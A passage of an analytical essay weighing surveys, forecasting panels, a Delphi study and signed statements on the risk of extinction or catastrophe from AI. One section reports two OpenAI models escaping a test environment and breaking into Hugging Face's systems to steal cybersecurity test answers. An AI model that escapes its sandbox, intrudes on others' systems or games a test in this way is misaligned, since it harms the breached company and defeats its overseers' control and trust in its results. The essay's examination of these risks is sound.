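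Field and colleagues don't claim to have found a consensus. One author developed the interview categories without a second person to check them. The interviews are also over a year old, and Axios reported in September 2026 that AI had since made "breathtaking leaps" in autonomy and in its ability to speed up AI research.

The divide may have narrowed too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic as co-authors alongside university researchers such as Andrew Barto, Dawn Song and Philip Torr. Few of them are likely to worry about being seen as crackpots. But co-authors choose one another, so the list doesn't show how many other academics take the idea seriously.

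### Knowledge or selection

| Group | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 5% | 16% |
| Safety and governance researchers, August 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
| Bensinger's respondents, May 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% | 40% |
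| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The specialists' median risk estimates are two to six times the median for published researchers, though the questions and dates differ. Both groups have drawbacks as sources of informed opinion, because specialists were often worried before they began working on safety, while many other researchers have hardly considered the risk.

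Selection alone could produce the whole difference, even if studying the subject had never changed anyone's mind. About one in ten published researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 25 per cent or more, compared with at least half of the summit respondents. By the formula used earlier for non-response, if people with such views were nine times as likely as others to attend the summit, they would make up half of the attendees. A ratio of nine seems quite plausible for choosing a career, though it would be absurd for answering an email.

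Selection alone could explain why safety specialists give high estimates of the risk, though this does not prove that it does. People who studied the arguments and found them weak have probably gone on to other work, so a survey of specialists would miss them. Selection can also affect surveys of forecasters. A commenter in the discussion *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* pointed out that forecasters who saw a high risk may already have left to become safety researchers, which would make the remaining forecasters less worried as a group.

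Differences between respondents within one survey are also hard to interpret. Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that the experts least familiar with safety concepts were the least concerned, but people may learn the concepts because they are concerned. Prior concern may also explain why respondents who had thought more about the subject gave Grace and colleagues higher estimates.

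Two tables in their preprint also contradict each other on this difference. In one, 71 per cent of those who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of more than 10 per cent, against 34 per cent of those who had thought little. The other puts the median answer at 5 per cent in both groups, but the median would have to be above 10 if 71 per cent of a group had answered above 10. At least one of the tables must be wrong. The 71 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the 38 per cent of all respondents who gave 10 or more, so it is unreliable.

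### Comparisons that could separate them

The most useful evidence would come from asking the same people before and after they learn about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did this on one evening at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a short talk arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band.

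Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the topic, nine raised their estimates after the talk and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Before the talk, people who knew a lot and people who knew a little had given similar estimates. This fits the idea that high estimates go with interest in the topic more than with knowledge of it, although everyone there had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. The study had no comparison group, and the speaker co-wrote it. It measured how persuasive one talk was, and an equally good talk by a sceptic might have lowered newcomers' estimates.

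Vael Gates came closer to removing selection bias. Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, and Gates's *Interviews* reports that 92 were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented them with the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and would resist being shut off. Opinion was split on both. Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That figure doesn't show which way their beliefs changed, and Gates had no comparison group of similar researchers who hadn't been interviewed.

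A randomised experiment could test whether studying the arguments changes researchers' estimates of existential risk from AI. A team could ask a random sample of published researchers for these estimates, pay a random half of them to spend a week studying the best arguments from both sides, and ask everyone again six months later. Because the halves were chosen at random, any difference between them beyond sampling error would be the effect of studying. If the half who studied moved from 5 per cent towards 25, the specialists' figure would deserve much more weight.

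Researchers could test the effect of longer study by recording the views of students entering safety programmes and surveying them for years, including those who drop out. The 2020 survey offers a hint of what they might find, since 69 per cent of its respondents had lowered their probability for the scenario of a single dominant AI after entering the field. They may have come to think other scenarios likelier, but study evidently doesn't make people more worried about every danger they started with.

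Surveying people who were assigned to the subject, such as civil servants moved to AI policy by their departments, would also help. They learn much of what the specialists know without having chosen the topic out of worry. The superforecasters whose views barely changed during the 2022 discussions are a partial example. Four months of argument may have been too little to persuade them, or the specialists' arguments may be less convincing to people who weren't already worried.

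## Forecasting panels and structured expert elicitation

Most answers to one-off surveys are never checked against what later happens, and respondents seldom have to defend them. Forecasting panels and Delphi studies are designed to get more careful answers by asking the same people repeatedly, collecting their reasons and showing them what others think. Some also pay participants for accuracy and score their forecasts once the outcomes are known.

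Three forecasting and expert elicitation projects have estimated the risk of severe harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study in late 2025.

| | AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Tournament, 2022 | LEAP, since 2025 | Delphi study, 2025 |
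|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same people asked again | No | Yes, within five months | Yes, monthly for at least three years | Yes, in three rounds |
| Written reasons | Not required | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Exchange between participants | None | Discussion in teams | They can compare their forecasts | Anonymous comments between rounds |
| Pay for accuracy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Organisers score forecasts later | No | Yes | Yes | No |

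Paying for accuracy only works if people do best by reporting what they really believe. Proper scoring rules have this property. The best known is the Brier score, a penalty of (p − x)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is q expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p equals q. A person who believes the chance is 30 per cent expects a penalty of 0.21 for answering 30 per cent, and 0.25 for answering either 10 or 50. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe how LEAP ties its members' pay to rules of this type.

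Paying forecasters for accuracy does not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the money. The penalties are also too small to matter. If humanity survives, the squared-error penalty is 0.0009 for a forecast of 3 per cent and 0.000016 for a forecast of 0.4 per cent.

### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended a month before the launch of ChatGPT, so its forecasts are now history. Rose Hadshar describes the AI results in a summary written with the institute. The 169 participants were probably 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. (The summary gives these two numbers the other way round, but its own table has answers from 88 superforecasters.)

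Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts in teams and wrote down their reasons, and each team summarised its members' main arguments. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations. For dates after 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict what the other experts and superforecasters will answer, and earn more the closer they get. There is some evidence that people who do this well are also good at short-range forecasting, but nobody knows whether they are also good at forecasting decades ahead.

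| Median forecast, October 2022 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, probably nothing in recorded history would count as a catastrophe by this definition, because even the deaths from the Black Death and the Mongol conquests were spread over decades.

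Neither definition includes disempowerment, so if AI took permanent control of the world but left most people alive, that would not count as a catastrophe in the tournament. The AI Impacts questions included that outcome, so the experts' 3 per cent for extinction doesn't conflict with published researchers' 5 per cent for extinction or disempowerment.

Superforecasters have given the lowest estimates of the risk of any carefully polled group. Their median probability of extinction from AI was one in a million by 2030 and about 1 in 260 by 2100. They also thought a nuclear catastrophe this century was about twice as likely as one caused by AI.

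Although superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI well below 1 per cent, they and the specialists both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity. But when asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the threats, superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second in their final answers. Hadshar suggests that they thought AI was underfunded compared with the other risks.

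### Whether doubt about AGI explains the low figures

A superforecaster might have given a low figure because they didn't expect advanced AI this century, or because they expected it to be safe. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. They defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world just as profoundly.

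On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. (The starting figures are lower than those in the table because not everyone answered the later survey.) The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, so most of the gap remains even when both groups assume AGI.

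Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, nevertheless guessed that about half of the disagreement came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. He could be right, because AGI by this definition only has to replace human workers, and two people who both expect that may still disagree about whether AI will go far beyond human ability. The tournament had no question about superintelligence.

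### Why months of argument changed so little

The two groups ended the tournament almost as far apart as they had started. Karger and colleagues think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if they had looked for support for what they already believed. This is easier when the question won't resolve for decades. In line with this, the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts only for the long run and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

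Confirmation bias could affect the sceptics just as much. McCluskey, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, says many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as more of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

The format didn't help either. There were 59 questions, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and having forgotten the details by then, and described teammates as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames".

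Some participants may not have heard the best arguments. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise in his part of the tournament, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as the specialists he met. If his experience was typical, the superforecasters' refusal to change their minds is weaker evidence against the case for danger than it first appears. They rejected the arguments they saw, which they read in comment threads while also answering questions about pandemics and nuclear war.

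Selection is another problem. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. One commenter pointed out that 51 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including extinction by AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and most hadn't changed their minds. A later project by the institute paired sceptics, who put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12 per cent, with worried forecasters, who put it at 20 per cent.

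### A monthly panel

LEAP's organisers tried to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. There were also 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

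LEAP defines experts much more broadly than AI Impacts does. It includes people who know about institutions and markets, which is useful if the danger depends on how governments and companies behave. But computer scientists make up less than a quarter of the experts, so a LEAP median can't show what AI researchers think.

Non-response could distort this panel too. Of the 4,013 people on the team's lists for the four groups, 280 had completed at least one survey by November 2025. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that the panel matches the original lists on observable characteristics, and say this leaves the main conclusions unchanged. But they can't weight for opinions they haven't collected, and busy experts who think the subject is overblown have little reason to sign up for three years of monthly questions.

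Those who joined took the work seriously. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Participants wrote over 600,000 words of explanation in total.

The institute misreported the answers to an early LEAP question. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panel members would say in 2030 that each description fitted best. The average expert answered 23 per cent for rapid progress, which the institute reported as a 23 per cent *chance* of rapid progress. But an expert could give that answer while being almost certain that most of the panel wouldn't choose "rapid". The institute corrected its report after readers pointed out the error online.

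LEAP's main advantage is that it surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that in April and May 2026, both groups expected AI to have more impact than they had nine months earlier. If a survey of different people had given a higher figure, the change in sample might have explained it, but a panel largely rules out that explanation as long as few members leave.

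### Risk under slow and rapid progress

LEAP turned to major risks in its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results. The question covered catastrophes directly caused by AI. A catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, or about 800 million people today.

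Panel members answered for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert's forecast of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

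The panel estimated that rapid progress multiplies the risk by five over the longer periods and by about twelve before 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because fast progress gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

The rapid scenario is closer to the claim about superhuman systems than anything in the AI Impacts surveys. It assumes that AI at least as good as the best humans exists by 2030, and a system built that soon would probably use much of today's technology. Under that assumption, the median expert put the chance of at least 800 million deaths at 10%. That is very far from a consensus that such systems would be safe, although the median doesn't show how many experts put the risk near zero.

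The 10 per cent applies only if progress is rapid, so it would be wrong to quote it as the panel's overall estimate. Someone who accepted the medians for both slow and rapid progress, and thought these were the only two possibilities and equally likely, would arrive at 6 per cent.

The 2022 tournament used the same threshold, and its AI experts gave a probability of 12 per cent by 2100 without assuming rapid progress. That figure came from about 30 people, many of them from a community concerned with existential risk, while LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists, so the difference between the two results doesn't mean that experts have become less worried.

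Forecasts for smaller disasters were much higher. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The public gave 35 per cent and superforecasters gave 70, so superforecasters don't think AI is harmless.

LEAP's catastrophe question also leaves out disempowerment. The closest question in the survey was about democracy. Of the world's ten largest economies, only China and Russia are now rated as authoritarian. The median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That could be reversed, so it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe in itself, but it is one way for people to start losing control of their future.

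### How much of the total risk comes from AI

The panel also estimated the probability of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. If AI progress is rapid, the median forecast was 15 per cent by 2100, compared with 10 per cent for a catastrophe caused by AI. The institute reports that the median expert attributed about 67 per cent of the total risk to AI.

It is tempting to think that the 67 per cent is simply 10 divided by 15. The institute actually calculated each person's own ratio and then took the median of those ratios, which can give a completely different answer. Suppose there were three experts:

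| | Catastrophe from AI | Catastrophe from any cause | Share due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| Expert B | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Expert C | 12% | 13% | 92% |

The medians are again 10 and 15 per cent, and dividing the first by the second still gives 67 per cent. But the median share is only 20 per cent. This can happen because the person with the median answer to one question needn't be the person with the median answer to the other.

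In LEAP's rapid scenario, the two methods happen to agree. In the slow scenario, the median share was roughly 30 per cent and the median AI risk was 2 per cent, but these medians do not reliably imply a total risk of 6 or 7 per cent.

The shares are also hard to interpret because experts who expect the same event may attribute it to different causes. Experts who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming involved in every way a catastrophe could happen, so a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If an AI system helps a terrorist group design a virus, one expert may attribute the deaths to AI and another may attribute them to the terrorists.

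### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues compared 24 risks from AI. Experts rated the risks in September 2025 and could add reasons. In October and again in November, they saw how everyone had answered, along with anonymous comments, and could revise their ratings. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

The experts rated only risks they knew about, so the number of answers varied from 34 to 163 per risk. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming "business as usual", with no extra precautions against AI's risks, and once assuming "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by organisations and governments. The team deliberately kept the description of pragmatic mitigations short, and concedes that experts may have imagined different policies.

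| Mean probability of catastrophic harm, late 2025 to 2030 | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had a mean above 10 per cent. With mitigations, only five did, though none of the 24 had a mean below 5 per cent.

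These figures are far higher than LEAP's forecast of between 0.08 and 1 per cent for a catastrophe by 2030. Most of the difference is probably because the Delphi study defines "catastrophic" more broadly. Its threshold of a million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of LEAP's, and it also counts $100 billion in losses, even if nobody dies. Hurricane Katrina did more damage than that in 2005. The Delphi experts gave false information a 12.8 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm, which is much more plausible for financial losses or damage to democracy than for a million deaths.

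The team didn't ask for an overall probability, and warns against deriving one from the individual risks. Adding them doesn't work, since eighteen risks of 10 per cent would total 180 per cent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent, but they overlap heavily. An AI that helped somebody make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between companies would make either more likely.

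Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, said in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that the nuclear power and aviation industries would treat risks at this level as intolerable. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk management frameworks would classify a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would probably require action. Spread evenly, that is about 2 per cent a year.

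The comparison is fair as a statement about attitudes, since people clearly accept more uncertainty about AI than about reactors, but it is weaker as a measurement. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk by testing its parts and studying past failures, whereas the Delphi figures, as the team says, summarise what experts believe. The experts were also rating harm from a technology used across the whole economy, not from a single power station. Still, even if their figure for weapons and cyberattacks were ten times too high, it would be strange for a regulator to ignore the remaining 2 per cent.

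Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts with the Delphi method, which is often used to build consensus. The experts agreed that developers of general-purpose AI and governments were most responsible for acting on nearly every risk, but they still disagreed sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record. When all of them chose their three main concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 per cent.

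The participants were specialists in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part. The earlier doubts about safety specialists therefore apply here too, and three rounds of comments among the participants would do little to remove them.

### Who has forecast AI progress well

Forecasts can be checked against what happens, unlike survey answers about worries. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these were about what AI could do. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome.

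| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Across all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts were too optimistic about green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. General optimism about new technology would have improved forecasts of AI and worsened forecasts of hydrogen, so the experts' better results on AI may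 partly reflect such optimism as well as knowledge.

Individual forecasters in both groups were also no more accurate than a simple forecast of no change or an extension of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts.

More recent evidence on AI supports the same conclusion. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups, and his own, with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd thinks that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have given good forecasts.

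Experts greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75 per cent by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student days. AI had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. The median expert also gave AI a 60 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of these seven famous problems in September 2026. AI Impacts put a similar question to over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and their median date was about 2054. Todd, who is on the LEAP panel and expected faster progress than most of its members, had given only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

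Todd's scorecard has limits because he chose which forecasts to include, and many of them depend on the same thing, how fast AI improves. If AI improves faster than expected, test scores, company revenue and mathematical discoveries will all exceed the forecasts, so someone who got them all right may have made only one correct judgment. The less dramatic forecasts also did well. Most people expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and Todd says there haven't been any.

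### From capabilities to extinction

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others, so knowing who foresaw AI's progress does little to settle how dangerous it is.

People with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting others' answers, gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of the AI experts had a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 per cent for AI experts as a whole, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers, which is a different skill from forecasting AI. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and often discuss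 forecasts with one another.

There are good reasons to think someone could forecast AI test scores well but extinction risk poorly. Forecasters can extrapolate test scores from past trends, and they soon learn whether they were right. To forecast extinction, they must also judge whether AI systems would pursue harmful goals, whether people would give them power, and whether governments would react in time. AI's progress in mathematics is very little help in judging any of these. The employment forecasts show how loosely AI's capabilities and its effects can be connected, because AI became far more capable than people expected while its effects on jobs stayed about as small as they had predicted.

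Waiting until 2100 won't settle the disagreement either. The experts who put the risk of AI wiping out humanity by then at 3 per cent gave survival a 97 per cent chance, and the superforecasters who put the risk at 0.38 per cent gave it 99.62 per cent. The ratio of the two is 1.03, so survival would shift the odds between the two views by only 3 per cent. An observer who had thought them equally credible would then favour the superforecasters by about 51 to 49.

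Some people gave low estimates of risk partly because they expected slow AI progress, and those estimates should rise now that progress has been fast. How far they should rise depends on what the same people said about a world with advanced AI. The tournament's superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.225 to 1 per cent when they assumed AGI by 2070, which was still well below the experts' estimate. LEAP's median expert went from 2 to 10 per cent for a catastrophe when assuming rapid AI progress.

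More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent.

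## Signed statements, joint reports and personal estimates

A signature shows that someone was willing to agree with a statement in public, but not how likely they think the danger is. Nobody counts the people who declined to sign or never received the statement, so signatures can't show what most experts think unless the group is small enough to check name by name. One expert's sincere signature does refute the claim that *all* experts dismiss extinction from AI.

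### The 2023 sentence

The Center for AI Safety's May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* commits its signatories to the view that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center kept the statement short because it thought people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It also wanted experts who took those risks seriously to know how many others did.

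Fortune (2023) put the number of signatories at over 300 on the day of publication. They included Hinton, Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Others, such as the environmentalist Bill McKibben, had no expertise in the subject. The Center for AI Safety reported in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

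Three hundred people are a small part of the field. AI Impacts had working email addresses for 18,459 published researchers that year. If 90% of them had considered the risk negligible, more than 1,800 would still have disagreed, so even a list six times as long would have been compatible with a consensus that the risk is negligible. Because the AI Impacts survey recorded low answers as well as high ones, it could test for such a consensus, and its results contradicted it.

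The list is more useful for testing claims about *leading* researchers. Hinton and Bengio signed, but LeCun, who shared their Turing Award, did not, so there was no consensus among the three. The Center's press release highlighted other small groups, including the two most cited computer scientists and the scientists behind every version of GPT. But the Center chose these groups after seeing who had signed, so they were bound to look impressive. A fairer test would define the leading researchers first and then check whether they had signed. The Center did also note that no leaders from Meta had signed.

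The press release's headline described the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had not agreed to a claim that strong. Someone could think extinction from AI is a hundred times less likely than nuclear war and still want governments to prioritize both.

### The 2026 request for tools to slow down

Three years later, in July 2026, employees of the companies building the most advanced systems published their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. It said that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It warned of "a real risk" that capabilities would then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. It called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing this progress.

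The statement contains no probability and doesn't mention extinction. It asks for the world to have the option to slow down, not for any company to do so now. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said "they don't want a pause". Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that there was "such strong consensus on this point". If so, the consensus was that tools for slowing down would be useful, and someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1 per cent could easily agree with that.

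The statement's own page gives the number of signatories as 1,171, slightly fewer than in Nolan's headline. Neither source says how many people work at these companies, so the percentage who signed can't be calculated from them. The chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. Employees risk little by publicly agreeing with their bosses, and some may have found it awkward not to sign.

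The 76 personal comments beneath the statement show that signatories interpreted the same request differently, which a count of signatures does not capture. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and of coordinating to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google wanted the technology to serve the public interest. Christian Ryan of Anthropic called an effort supported by the United States "existential", but was referring to prosperity and the liberties of the free world.

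Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the 2026 statement, whereas none of the company's leaders had signed the 2023 one. The two statements make different requests, and Meta's leadership had changed, so his signature does not necessarily show that the company changed its view. Dawn Song, who signed the 2026 statement as a Meta vice-president, had signed the earlier one as a professor at Berkeley.

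### What researchers said in September 2026

The July statement followed a security breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. In September, researchers went further than the statement and spoke openly about extinction.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his accusation that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

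Two days later Chivers reported that Paul Christiano saw a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Christiano had written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. He gave no figure, and his warning would cover disempowerment as well as extinction.

Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called this "ridiculously high". *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report from 29 September carried by the Jerusalem Post, describes the video in which he said this. Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected the video along with testimonies from other current and former AI laboratory staff. In another testimony, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe of OpenAI said it was "anybody's guess" whether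 AI would cure cancer, take every job or leave everyone dead.

These statements show that some of the people building frontier AI don't think it is safe. They can't show how common such views are inside the companies, because the speakers volunteered and Palisade was looking for people who were worried. Hubinger is a safety specialist, so his estimate may be higher for the same reasons as those of the specialists surveyed earlier. Those reasons apply less well to Coxon, whose job was to make the models more capable.

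The heads of the companies then joined in. As Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Who Can Say No?*, Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the pace at which it improves frontier systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but thought the details still needed work. They were again agreeing about speed, and could hold very different views of how likely extinction is.

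### Researchers who disagreed

Other researchers objected within days. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, took the title from a phrase in one of the warnings and asked which outcomes are as bad as extinction. Risk analysts often break a risk down into three factors:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability.

A risk's hazard is the probability of the harmful event, its exposure is the value of what the event threatens, and its vulnerability is how badly the event would damage what is exposed. Benthall argued that the warnings specified only the exposure, which was everyone. He thought "AI" was too vague a term for a hazard and that more ordinary harms were much more likely. He also found the warnings' timing suspicious, because AI companies were about to sell shares to the public.

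The complaint about vague outcomes is fair, and it also applies to the AI Impacts wording, but Hubinger and Nanda specifically named extinction. Their statements are vague about the hazard, since neither the posts nor the video reports explain what kind of system would kill everyone or how. Extinction could also have a 10 per cent chance even if ordinary harms are much more likely.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) challenged the usual interpretation of the Hugging Face breach in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argued that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their account, the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, which made harmful shortcuts the logical choice. They considered the breach a failure of security and oversight, and proposed holding the company liable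 as the remedy.

This is a good argument for liability but a weaker one for dismissing the danger. If ordinary commercial pressure leads a company to build agents that break into other firms' systems, it could also lead the company to make the same mistake with more capable agents. Tucker and colleagues call catastrophic risk "scientifically contested", which matches the surveys, but this doesn't mean experts agree that the risk is negligible.

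LeCun, who expects superhuman AI to need different designs from today's, said that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). The mathematician Klainerman, in an essay published after the warnings, wrote that fears of extinction were widely exaggerated. The journalist Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill one another, but a journalist's opinion doesn't help to show what researchers believe.

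Some well-known scientists were undecided. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced a move into AI safety. Timothy Gowers, an earlier winner, joined the scientific advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute. That October, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explained that he had joined despite not being an expert and being less concerned than Tsimerman. He didn't know how worried to be, but he wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about the problem because so much was at stake.

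Until recently, Gowers worried more about climate change than about AI, and he admits that people who know the subject have long had replies to the kind of arguments he used to make against extinction risk. Counting names on the websites of safety organisations would still put him among the alarmed. Many signatories may be in a similar position. The reasoning that persuaded Gowers to take part applies even if the probability of extinction is small.

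### Hinton's two figures

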